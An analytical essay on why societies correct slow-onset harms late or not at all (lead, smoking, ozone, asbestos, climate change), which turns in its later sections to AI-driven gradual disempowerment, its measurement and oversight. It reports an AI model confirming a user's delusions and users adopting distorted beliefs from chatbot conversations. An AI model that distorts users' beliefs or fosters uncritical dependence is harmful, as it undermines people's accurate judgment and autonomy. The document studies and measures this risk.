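Victims' stories seem to help win support for bills meant to prevent similar deaths. In *The power of victim narrative* (2026), the psychologist Krystia Reed and her colleagues asked people to vote on proposed laws, some of which came with a victim's name and story. Participants were more likely to approve those bills. When the researchers separated the name from the story, only the story made a difference. In UTEP's *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026), Reed warns that sympathy can also win support for laws that don't work.

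In *Driving Public Support*, Socia (2022) measured support among 1,000 American adults for a bill against using a phone while driving. Naming the bill after a pedestrian killed by a distracted driver raised support overall, but only certain kinds of victim produced the increase.

The five cases fit this fairly well. Stories about named victims probably mattered most for drunk driving. State legislatures passed 478 laws against it between 1981 and 1985, just after Candy Lightner and other parents began telling their stories. The 1966 car-safety act had no such victim at its centre, with the possible exception of Nader. Mining reform followed disasters that killed many men at once. People like Roy Castle helped campaigns for indoor smoking bans, but cigarette consumption had already been falling for years.

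Reformers curbed lead, London's smoke and acid rain while citing almost no victims by name. When the Reagan administration considered weakening the lead limits, the columnist Jack Anderson attacked it for endangering "hundreds of thousands of anonymous preschoolers". Although the children were unnamed, the administration backed down, partly because blood surveys had shown that the limits were working.

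### Small steps or sudden jumps

Several of these reforms were not very gradual. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, is the classic defence of small steps. Lindblom argued that officials can't compare every possible policy against every goal, and that they do better to consider a few options close to current policy, make a limited change, see what happens and adjust.

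In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), which covers issues such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy usually barely changes for years and then changes a great deal in a short time. They argued that politicians can deal with only a few issues at once, so they leave most issues to a small circle of specialists and interested companies. Policy changes when a new image of the problem attracts outsiders, who take it to a different committee, agency or court. In later work on federal budgets, they and their colleagues found many more tiny changes, and more huge ones, than a bell curve would produce.

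Before 1964, representatives of tobacco growers and manufacturers quietly settled policy with a few members of Congress and officials at the Department of Agriculture. The Surgeon General's report that year gave other agencies and the states a reason to intervene.

The laws of 1956, 1966 and 1970 granted new powers abruptly, and officials then used them gradually. Britain's Clean Air Act of 1956 gave councils power over household fires, which they used one district at a time. The American act of 1966 gave the federal government authority over the design of every new car for the first time, and officials spent the next half-century applying it device by device.

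The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is the hardest of these reforms to describe as a small step. Congress demanded a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars within about five years, though nobody had yet shown that carmakers could achieve it. The political scientist Charles Jones called legislating beyond what anyone knew how to do "speculative augmentation". Policymakers then returned to the small adjustments Lindblom described. The EPA and Congress repeatedly postponed the deadlines, and carmakers met the targets for carbon monoxide and unburned fuel only in the early 1980s.

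Smoking is the best example of reform made entirely in small steps. Demos' *Good Rules* describes an "incremental and opportunistic" approach of raising taxes and banning smoking first in public buildings and later in bars. Lindblom also answered his critics well in 1979, when he argued that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy faster than a rare large one.

But in three of the most important cases, the small steps depended on a sudden change in the law that gave somebody the authority to take them. Incremental reform is a much better explanation of how officials improved these policies than of how the policies began.

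### The conditions that survive the test

Measurable outcomes helped in every case, but they are not enough to correct a harm. Officials counted gun deaths for decades, and X-rays have shown black lung returning since about 2000. National blood surveys for lead began only after the first effective step against it. Measurement helped most by protecting a reform that had already started.

Identifiable victims sped up some reforms, but other reforms had none. An affordable substitute probably helped too. Lead had one, and lead exposure fell much faster than deaths from smoking, since cigarettes had no such substitute for most of the period. However, much of that difference comes from how slowly cancer develops.

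Three conditions do better, because reform stalled where they were missing:

- **A cause that officials and courts will accept.** Smoking policy barely moved before 1964, and disagreement about causes has held back gun control. The standard need not be certainty, since American judges upheld the lead limits on the basis of a significant risk.
- **A rule that somebody can enforce.** London's early smoke laws failed this test, and so far the silica limit for coal mines has too.
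- **Opponents whom reformers can divide or pay.** Acid rain bills kept failing until Congress had free allowances to distribute, though the change of leaders in 1989 also helped.

The evidence for these three comes from a handful of cases, and the last is hard to use for prediction because a split is much easier to see afterwards. In 1965 hardly anyone would have guessed that GM would turn against leaded gasoline.

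## Allowing for the harms that were never corrected

Suppose people in 1980 knew of 20 slow-onset harms, and societies have since corrected five of them. A writer who cites only those five will report a success rate of 100 percent, when the true rate is 25 percent. An honest writer can make this mistake, because agencies publicise falling death rates and books about progress rarely devote a chapter to a harm that has barely changed in forty years.

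The standard example of this survivorship bias is the statistician Abraham Wald's study of bombers that returned with damage during the Second World War. They had few holes around the engines because most planes hit there did not return. Uncorrected harms are easier to find than the lost bombers were, because people are still living with them.

### Choosing harms before knowing how they ended

A fair list includes harms because of what people knew at a fixed date, whatever happened later. For 1980, the procedure might be:

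1. Include every harm that an official scientific body or a government had by then publicly called serious, and whose total was building up over years or decades.
2. Leave out harms that societies had already corrected, such as London's coal smoke.
3. Choose the measure and the territory before looking at the results.
4. Check every harm in the same later year.

Two American government documents from 1980 could supply a list of harms to follow up. *The Global 2000 Report to the President* covers forests, species, acid rain, carbon dioxide and the ozone layer. The health department's *Objectives for the Nation* covers 15 areas, including smoking, safety at work, nutrition and drug misuse. Anyone who followed up every item would have to include drug overdoses, which now kill more than ten times as many Americans a year as in 1980.

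The six harms below are a much smaller sample. They show how the sorting works but can't provide a success rate, because their outcomes were already known when they were picked.

### Six harms from around 1980

**Ozone depletion.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting production, took effect in 1989, and countries have since stopped making nearly all the chemicals it originally covered. The delay between warning and action was therefore 15 years at most. It helped that only a few companies made CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, came to support a treaty. Luck helped too. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* points out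 that scientists found the ozone hole over Antarctica while doing research for another purpose.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly and unevenly. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 by mass of ozone lost. A year later, unusually strong winds around Antarctica helped produce the seventh-largest hole in 48 years by area, according to the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2026). The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, but it would have been 1 to 2 million larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak, an effect of the treaty that comparing only those two years would hide. NOAA still expects recovery later this century, although Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track it.

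**Persistent fluorinated chemicals**, known as PFAS, repel water and grease, and some hardly break down. By 1980 a few chemists had reported finding them in human blood, but no government had called them a serious danger. The manufacturers 3M and DuPont had more worrying results from animal tests and did not publish them. A strict version of the rule would therefore leave PFAS out. This is a weakness in the rule, because it misses harms that companies kept quiet about.

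3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, one of the main PFAS. Average PFOS levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 85 percent between 1999 and 2018. But manufacturers partly replaced the old chemicals with other PFAS, and in 2023 the US Geological Survey estimated that at least 45 percent of the country's tap water contained one or more PFAS.

The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898. World production peaked at about 4.8 million tonnes a year in the late 1970s and is now roughly a quarter of that. Britain banned asbestos in 1999, and in 2024 the United States banned the last type it still imported. India uses far more than it did in 1980 and has become the largest importer. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to exposure at work. Many of these deaths are in countries that have stopped using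 asbestos, because the cancers take decades to develop.

Leaded gasoline also lingered in poorer countries before it disappeared, so a harm that has moved there may be on its way to being corrected. But asbestos still has willing sellers, and no technology forces its buyers to switch, as the catalytic converter did with leaded gasoline.

**Climate change.** In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5. The concentration rose from about 339 parts per million in 1980 to about 427 in 2025. Annual emissions from fossil fuels roughly doubled over the same period, to about 38 billion tonnes. Some countries have made large cuts, and since 1990 Britain has about halved the emissions produced on its territory. But much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so halving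 emissions only slows the increase in harm, rather than halving the harm as halving crashes would.

In the late 1960s Britain's Swann Committee warned that feeding antibiotics to farm animals could breed resistant bacteria. According to the European Environment Agency, the committee anticipated many of the later problems, but nobody followed up its concerns about resistance until the 1990s. In 2006 the European Union banned farmers from using antibiotics to make animals grow faster.

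The largest study of antibiotic resistance attributes 1.14 million deaths to it in 2021, compared with 1.06 million in 1990. World population grew by nearly half in those years, so the death rate fell by more than a quarter, mainly because far fewer young children died of infections. But resistance is still spreading. The World Health Organization found that it increased between 2018 and 2023 in over 40 percent of the combinations of bacteria and drugs it monitored. The largest study forecasts 1.9 million deaths from resistance in 2050.

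**Obesity.** In 1976 a British government research group called obesity one of the most important public health problems of the time. More than a billion people worldwide were obese in 2022. Among American adults, the rate was about 15 percent in the late 1970s, 42 percent in 2017–18 and 40 percent in 2021–23. Gallup's surveys, which rely on self-reported weight, also show a recent fall as more people take the new weight-loss drugs, but it is too early to call this a correction.

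| | Then | Latest | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | CFC production near its peak | Nearly all production ended | Corrected at the source, ozone still recovering |
| PFAS | Little public evidence | Older types down, others in wide use | Partly corrected |
| Asbestos | 4.8 million tonnes a year | About a quarter of that | Reduced, and moved to poorer countries |
| Climate change | 339 parts per million | 427 | Growing |
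| Antibiotic resistance | No worldwide count | 1.14 million deaths a year | Growing, though deaths per person have fallen |
| Obesity | 15 percent of US adults | 40 percent | Growing, with a possible recent turn in the US |

Only one of the six harms (17 percent) counts as corrected. Deaths at work, road deaths, smoking, leaded gasoline and acid rain were also serious and well known in 1980, and all five have at least halved in the United States since then, measured as rates where population matters. Adding them raises the share to six of 11, or 55 percent. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often societies correct slow harms. The five came from a list of successes, and most of the original six are famous because they are still problems.

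The result also depends on the place and time considered. The figure would be lower than 55 percent for the whole world, since more than a billion people still use tobacco. Black lung among American coal miners would have counted as corrected in the late 1990s, before it returned.

### A list with the opposite bias

*Late lessons from early warnings* is not a fair sample either, though it seems a natural corrective to Pinker's record of progress. David Gee, one of its editors, describes the 14 cases in the 2001 volume as "very well known hazards" (*The Precautionary Principle*). Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, confirm that in every case early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The volume's editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

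For the 2013 volume, the editors chose topics with advice from the European Environment Agency's scientific committee, an advisory board and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental health experts that the asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff helped found. The agency says it approached only authors who had already studied their cases extensively. Herbert Needleman co-wrote the chapter on leaded gasoline, and Joe Farman, who co-discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs in the earlier volume. They knew the evidence better than almost anyone, but they had also taken part in the disputes they described.

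The second volume is somewhat more varied. It has a chapter on false alarms and, according to Pick-upau's *The Cost of Ignoring the Warning Signs*, five stories about the benefits of responding quickly. But the two volumes can't be used to estimate how often societies ignore warnings, because the editors mostly looked for cases of ignored warnings. The volumes also include harms that were eventually corrected, such as those from leaded gasoline and CFCs. They are most useful for explaining delays and for dates that other researchers can check.

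### Harms not corrected yet, and harms nobody remembers

Defenders of the argument from past corrections can reply that climate change and obesity may still be corrected. Suppose societies eventually correct every harm, a quarter of them 20 years after the first warnings, a quarter after 40, a quarter after 60 and the rest after 80. At 50 years, half the harms would still be uncorrected and could be mistaken for permanent failures.

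The delays give this reply some support. The 1979 climate warning is now 47 years old, and three of the nine delays calculated for the earlier cases were longer: leaded gasoline, London's smoke, and silica in coal mines, where the delay continues. But societies eventually tackled the harms in all the earlier cases except silica, so these cases probably make long delays look rarer than they are.

A fairer comparison gives every harm the same amount of time, such as 30 years from the first credible warning to an effective measure. Ozone depletion passes this test, but asbestos, climate change, antibiotic resistance and obesity all fail it, whatever happens to them later. The test is also more useful for any harm that might become irreversible, because a correction after 80 years would come too late.

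Another reply is that people forget harms that someone stopped early. In the example of 20 harms, suppose regulators had also stopped ten others before anyone thought of listing them. The true success rate would then be 15 out of 30, or half, instead of a quarter. Such cases are hard to find because they leave little to see. Americans remember Frances Kelsey, the drug reviewer who kept thalidomide off the US market in the early 1960s, mainly because thousands of babies were born with damaged limbs in countries that had approved it.

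Harms that reform corrected can even end up on lists of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner found that about a third of the 88 supposed false alarms they reviewed were real risks. One was acid rain, which is among the better examples of learning from error. Yet Wildavsky, who made the general case for learning from error, argued in 1995 that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, lakes or health. Government scientists reported the following year that it had damaged sensitive mountain forests, and later evidence on fine particles made his claim about health look much weaker.

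### Harms that destroy the ability to respond

Even a longer list of failures would leave out any harm that destroyed a society's ability to respond. That society could not later count the harm among the problems it had solved.

Imagine 100 societies, 50 of which suffer such a harm. Only five of those 50 keep their ability to respond. That leaves 55 societies able to look back, five of which have been through the harm. They would judge the risk of suffering it to be 5 in 55, or 9 percent, when it was really 50 percent. They would also notice that every society among them that had suffered the harm had overcome it, when the true survival rate was 10 percent.

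*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies this reasoning to disasters such as asteroid impacts. If a catastrophe has probability *P*, and observers survive it or still evolve after it with probability *Q*, the true risk exceeds the risk they would infer from their own past by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

When *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, the factor is 5.5. As *Q* approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and a clean record no longer gives any reassurance.

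This argument is easy to overuse. *How to Select Observers* (2020) warns that changing the assumptions can completely change such effects, and asks anyone who invokes them to state those assumptions. Suppose the harm ruins either 10 or 90 of 100 societies, and nobody knows which. Picking one of the 100 at random and finding that it works well favours the lower figure by nine to one. But if only working societies can ask the question, then anyone who asks it was guaranteed to find their own society working, so finding this favours neither figure. Philosophers disagree about which description fits people reasoning about their own past. On either view, the argument only weakens one reason for thinking such harms are rare, and gives no reason to think they are common.

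Survivorship bias also depends on how far the harm reaches. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats it as negligible in records of wars before 1960, because until then a war was very unlikely to affect all of humanity, so someone was always left to record the deaths. Cases where a country lost self-government can also be studied, because neighbours and later historians can describe what happened.

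### Societies that lost self-government gradually

Rome kept its Senate, consuls and elections after Augustus took control in 27 BC, and many Romans could tell themselves that the Republic continued, but it was never restored. In Florence, the Medici family controlled the republic from 1434, largely by managing who could be drawn for office. Florentines expelled them in 1494 and again in 1527, but they returned both times, and in 1532 a Medici became duke. These two cases show that a gradual loss can be permanent, but they are famous because they ended badly, so they are no guide to how often that happens.

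A better test includes every recorded decline in democracy. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that rates countries with the help of thousands of experts, counts 99 episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 percent of them. Of all 99 declines, 11 percent stopped short of a breakdown and 46 percent were reversed after one. Somewhat more than half of these democracies therefore recovered, at least for a time.

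The breakdown figure probably overstates how fragile democracies are. V-Dem counts a decline only once it has become substantial, so it leaves out attempts to weaken democracy that courts or voters blocked at the start, just as lists of hazards leave out harms that were stopped early. More than half of all democracies have had no such decline since 1994.

The recovery figure may be too optimistic. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines countries that returned to democracy after an authoritarian period. Before 1994, about four in five kept their regained level of democracy for at least five years. Since then only Mali and Malawi have, about one in ten, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Departing rulers often leave loyal judges and restrictive laws behind, and their successors sometimes welcome the extra powers. Five years at the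 same level is a demanding standard, though, and a country can slip below it while remaining a democracy.

Timing seems to matter a great deal. Successful reversals began on average within four to six years of the start of the decline. V-Dem finds that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has regained its earlier level after a decline lasting more than a decade. This would be expected if people lose the means of resisting as they lose power, as in the second equation of the toy model. But the most skilful autocrats may both last longest and be hardest to remove, in which case acting sooner would help less than the averages suggest.

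The finding also depends partly on definitions. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts a recovery only if it closely follows the decline and is a reaction to it. It therefore leaves out Ghana, where a coup in 1981 preceded a return towards democracy that began in 1992, and treats Pinochet's Chile as a lasting dictatorship. Chile has been a democracy again since 1990, so a long loss of democracy is not always permanent, although Chileans had to wait 17 years.

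These histories are fairly good evidence that a society can lose much of its ability to correct its own mistakes and later regain it. They are much weaker evidence about a loss that affects every country at once. The rulers in these cases were people who grew old, quarrelled and needed their subjects to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Opponents could flee abroad, and foreign governments sometimes helped them. However, V-Dem finds that outside pressure works only where resistance at home is already strong.

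## Could AI-driven disempowerment be measured, and would its victims be known?

Past autocrats needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which limited how badly they could treat them. In their January 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit on governments, along with similar limits on companies and culture.

### How people could lose influence

The argument has six steps:

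1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people's work and cooperation.
3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs.
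4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, AI can supply them more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, for example.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to secure what they need to survive.

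AI-driven disempowerment could happen without any AI rebelling, because competition pushes people to hand over decisions. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to a faster and cheaper rival, and governments face similar pressure from other countries.

A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Governments funded by oil need their citizens' consent less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by taxes on AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government could build machines that would obey it.

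Some remedies could make the problem worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a generous income. People keep their standard of living, but the government no longer needs their taxes, and they now depend on its payments.

The third step is the most debatable. Pensioners do little paid work, yet political parties compete hard for their votes. Norway is still a democracy after earning enormous sums from oil and gas, though it was already one before it found oil. These examples show that people can keep their influence when the state needs them less. But pensioners and Norwegians live in countries that still need millions of workers, and no country has yet tried to do without a human workforce.

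### Growing richer while losing influence

In *relative disempowerment*, people keep or even increase their wealth but control a shrinking share of what happens. Suppose an economy produces $100,000 per person, and people direct the use of $80,000 of it. Decades later it produces $500,000 per person, but people direct only $150,000 and AI systems direct the rest. People control nearly twice as much as before, but their share has dropped from 80 to 30 percent.

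The same could happen in politics and culture. Citizens might enjoy less crime and better public services while elections had less and less effect on policy. Kulveit and colleagues compare human culture in such a future to that of Indigenous peoples in North America today, who have new ways to make and share their art but are marginal in the countries where they live.

Ordinary statistics might not show disempowerment. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse only later, before AI can do every task, so wage data alone would look good for years. The harms of smoking and lead were also hard to detect at first, but they eventually left people measurably sicker or less able than others, which relative disempowerment might never do.

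### Four possible indicators

Death counts became useful once officials agreed on what to count, had earlier figures for comparison, and could collect the data without relying on an employer's goodwill. Nobody had to show that a death was harmful. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators of human influence, and four of them compare with death counts as follows:

| | Agreed definition | Baseline | Independent collector | Clear link to harm |
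|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labour's share of income | Mostly, with rival versions | Yes, since 1947 in the US | Yes | Weak, because owners are people too |
| AI's share of output | No | Close to zero until recently | Possible | Weak, because people may still direct the AI |
| Decisions made without people | No | Poor | Difficult, because organisations hold the records | Fairly strong for important decisions |
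| AI-made culture | No | Good, from work published before 2022 | Possible | Weak |

AI's share of output is hard even to define. Suppose a lawyer uses a $5 AI service to do $1,000 of work in the time that $500 of work used to take. AI accounts for 0.5 percent of the output if its share is measured by what the service cost, but half if it is measured by the extra work the lawyer got done.

A count of decisions made without people would miss those that a person approves with little review. If a bank clerk approves an AI system's loan recommendations every five seconds, the bank's records will show that a person made each decision. The share of recommendations that the clerk overturns is more informative, but a low share could mean that the recommendations are good. A better test would be to slip in some obviously wrong recommendations and see how many the clerk catches. Airports already test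 baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

To measure AI's role in culture, researchers can compare new books, songs and articles with those from before 2022. But many works now mix human and AI contributions, and software for telling them apart makes mistakes. It is also unclear how much influence AI-made works have, since AI-written news could change what millions of voters believe while an AI-written recipe does little harm.

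### Labour's share of income

American workers received 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives a lower figure for the same quarter because it uses Commerce Department data on the income of the whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues, using yet another source, describe the share as stable at around 60 percent for over a century. Comparisons between years therefore have to use a single series, as with deaths at work.

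Most of the fall came before modern AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 63.9 percent in early 2000, a figure the Bureau published in 2017 and may have revised since. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. So of the 11 points lost since 2000, roughly 7 to 10 were lost before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Part of the fall may be a result of how the share is measured. In 2013 the economist Michael Elsby and his colleagues attributed about a third of the decline up to then to the way statisticians estimate how much of a self-employed person's income is pay.

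The recent figures look a little like relative disempowerment. Real hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent. But much of the gain went to companies, whose profits rose by about $400 billion in the second quarter, according to Crosby. People own those companies, directly or through pension funds, so a falling labour share mainly shows workers losing ground to owners. It would show people losing ground to AI only if the owners had also stopped deciding what to do with the money.

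### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct measurement, based on 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's AI model Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their moral judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. It mostly measures the potential for this, since a conversation rarely shows what a person truly values or does afterwards.

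To protect privacy, AI models did the reading. A small version of Claude first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger version then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. For example, it would rate a conversation as severe if Claude had confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. The main results were:

| | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
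|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% | 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development. In some of the relationship conversations, users asked Claude what to say to a partner at every step and apparently sent its messages word for word.

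The ratings are approximate. In tests, more than 95 percent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. They also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted following Claude's advice but never came back to say so.

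Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction could easily miss the problem or make it worse.

These results concern individuals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried about institutions. A woman could hold accurate beliefs and act on her own values in every conversation, yet live under a government that no longer needs her. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two, though it is still a hypothesis. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, important work may gradually stop reflecting human values. Like a blood test for lead,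 the study measures exposure rather than the resulting harm, but in the case of AI nobody yet knows what level is dangerous.

The study was also not independent, since two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment. But the team published its instructions to the AI, so other companies can apply the same scales to their own chatbots.

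### What outsiders can see

AI companies alone hold much of the relevant data, and outside researchers need their permission to use it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. This is some evidence of how far AI is taking over an important kind of human work, though it does not measure how much influence people have lost.

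METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a serious reason. METR still had more freedom than the Bureau of Mines did when it studied leaded gasoline, because METR could publish its main conclusions and say where Anthropic had removed evidence.

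METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why outside access matters. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up from AI at less than double, while a private version called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low in July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

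A British parliamentary committee has since asked for the full assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked to see the full assessment in confidence by 11 December.

### Separating AI from other causes

Even perfect data on influence would not show why it was falling. Voters may lose influence because of party funding or gerrymandering, and workers may lose it because of weaker unions or foreign competition. Sharma and colleagues could not explain the trend they found. It began around the time Anthropic released new models, but the mix of people rating conversations may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

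Natural experiments can help with narrow questions. Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked there for most of April 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian software developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that bypass such blocks. This shows how quickly people came to rely on the technology, but a month is too short to reveal a loss of influence.

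A better study would measure how much decisions depend on what people want. Suppose 200 town councils want an AI system that drafts policies and recommends decisions, and a lottery picks 100 of them to get it first. Researchers poll residents on each proposal and record what the council does. At the start, councils adopt 70 percent of the proposals that most residents support and 40 percent of those that most residents oppose, a gap of 30 points. Two years later the gap is 15 points in the councils with AI and 25 in the others. The gap fell by 15 points with AI and by 5 without it, so AI probably caused the additional 10-point drop. The gap could instead end up larger in the councils with AI, if the system helped councillors understand what residents wanted.

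Such a study would miss the effects that matter most to Kulveit and colleagues. If the national government came to depend less on taxes from workers, residents of all 200 towns would lose influence, so comparing the towns would not reveal the loss. Leaded gasoline was similarly hard to study because almost everyone was exposed. Researchers compared periods and, much later, places near racetracks, but a worldwide change in who does the work may not allow similar comparisons.

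Regulators might not need to separate every cause, since the 1976 ruling on leaded gasoline did not require the EPA to. But the EPA could at least point to a blood lead level at which people fell ill.

### Who could stand for the loss?

Workers who lose their jobs to AI would be easy to identify, and many would have unions or former colleagues to speak for them. It would often be hard to prove that AI was responsible, since companies cut jobs for many reasons. A larger problem is that these workers would ask for money, new jobs or retraining. Payments would relieve their hardship without restoring their influence, and they might end up with even less influence if the payments made them dependent on the state.

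People harmed by AI companions can make an even stronger emotional case. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with its chatbots. She campaigned for safer chatbots much as Candy Lightner had campaigned against drunk driving. But age limits and safer designs would do little to protect people from companies or governments that no longer need them.

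Many other victims may not see themselves as victims. Some users in the Claude study regretted sending messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them, so any complaint would probably have to come from their families.

People harmed by automated government decisions may be better representatives. From 2015, an Australian scheme called Robodebt used a crude calculation, not AI, to claim money back from welfare recipients. It wrongly raised about 470,000 debts, and in 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million. The victims could show what had happened to them. One obvious remedy is to have a person with enough time and authority check each case, which would also preserve some human influence.

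Addressing a visible harm can also reduce a hidden one if the same remedy works for both. Bans on indoor smoking protected non-smokers and also led some smokers to quit. Some reforms, such as the lead limits, succeeded without famous victims, but their supporters could point to physical damage. Someone whose vote counts for a little less than it did ten years ago has no physical damage to point to and may not have noticed the change.

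### Why better data are feasible

Many of these measurement problems have practical solutions. Statistical agencies already collect confidential figures from competing companies and publish only the totals, and in the United States their staff can go to prison for disclosing a company's answers. AI companies could report to such an agency on the same terms. Governments could also require the largest chatbot providers to rate a random sample of conversations on a common set of scales and have outsiders check the ratings.

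Measuring human involvement in decisions need not be expensive. An agency could pick 2,000 loan, hiring and welfare decisions at random and find out whether a person had the time, information and authority to change each one. If people had no real say in 30 percent of them, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Companies might respond by employing people to approve whatever the AI recommends, so the agency would also need to test whether those employees catch errors deliberately placed in the recommendations.

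These figures would provide a baseline, though they would not settle how much human influence is enough. Unless someone surveys decisions soon, researchers in 2040 will have to guess how much say people had in the 2020s, much as McFarland and colleagues had to reconstruct children's lead exposure for the years before the first blood surveys.

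## Could AI-driven disempowerment be corrected in time, and by whom?

Good statistics on human influence would help only if somebody acted on them, and many people would stand to lose from limits on AI. Developers and investors would lose money, governments would fear falling behind rivals, and ordinary users would lose a service they like. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that ChatGPT alone reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

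### Who would lose from limits on AI

Earlier reformers usually faced opposition from either a few rich companies, as with tobacco, or millions of households, as with London's coal fires. Reformers of AI could face both at once. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc in which AI entrepreneurs ally with the workers, service firms and infrastructure providers that depend on them for income.

Such a bloc would grow with time. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated five kinds of technological risk, quotes a Senate committee on vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastic. By the 1970s about 1 percent of the country's output was associated with the vinyl chloride industry, so restricting the chemical was far harder than it would have been before production began.

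AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund opposes having AI laws that differ from state to state, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

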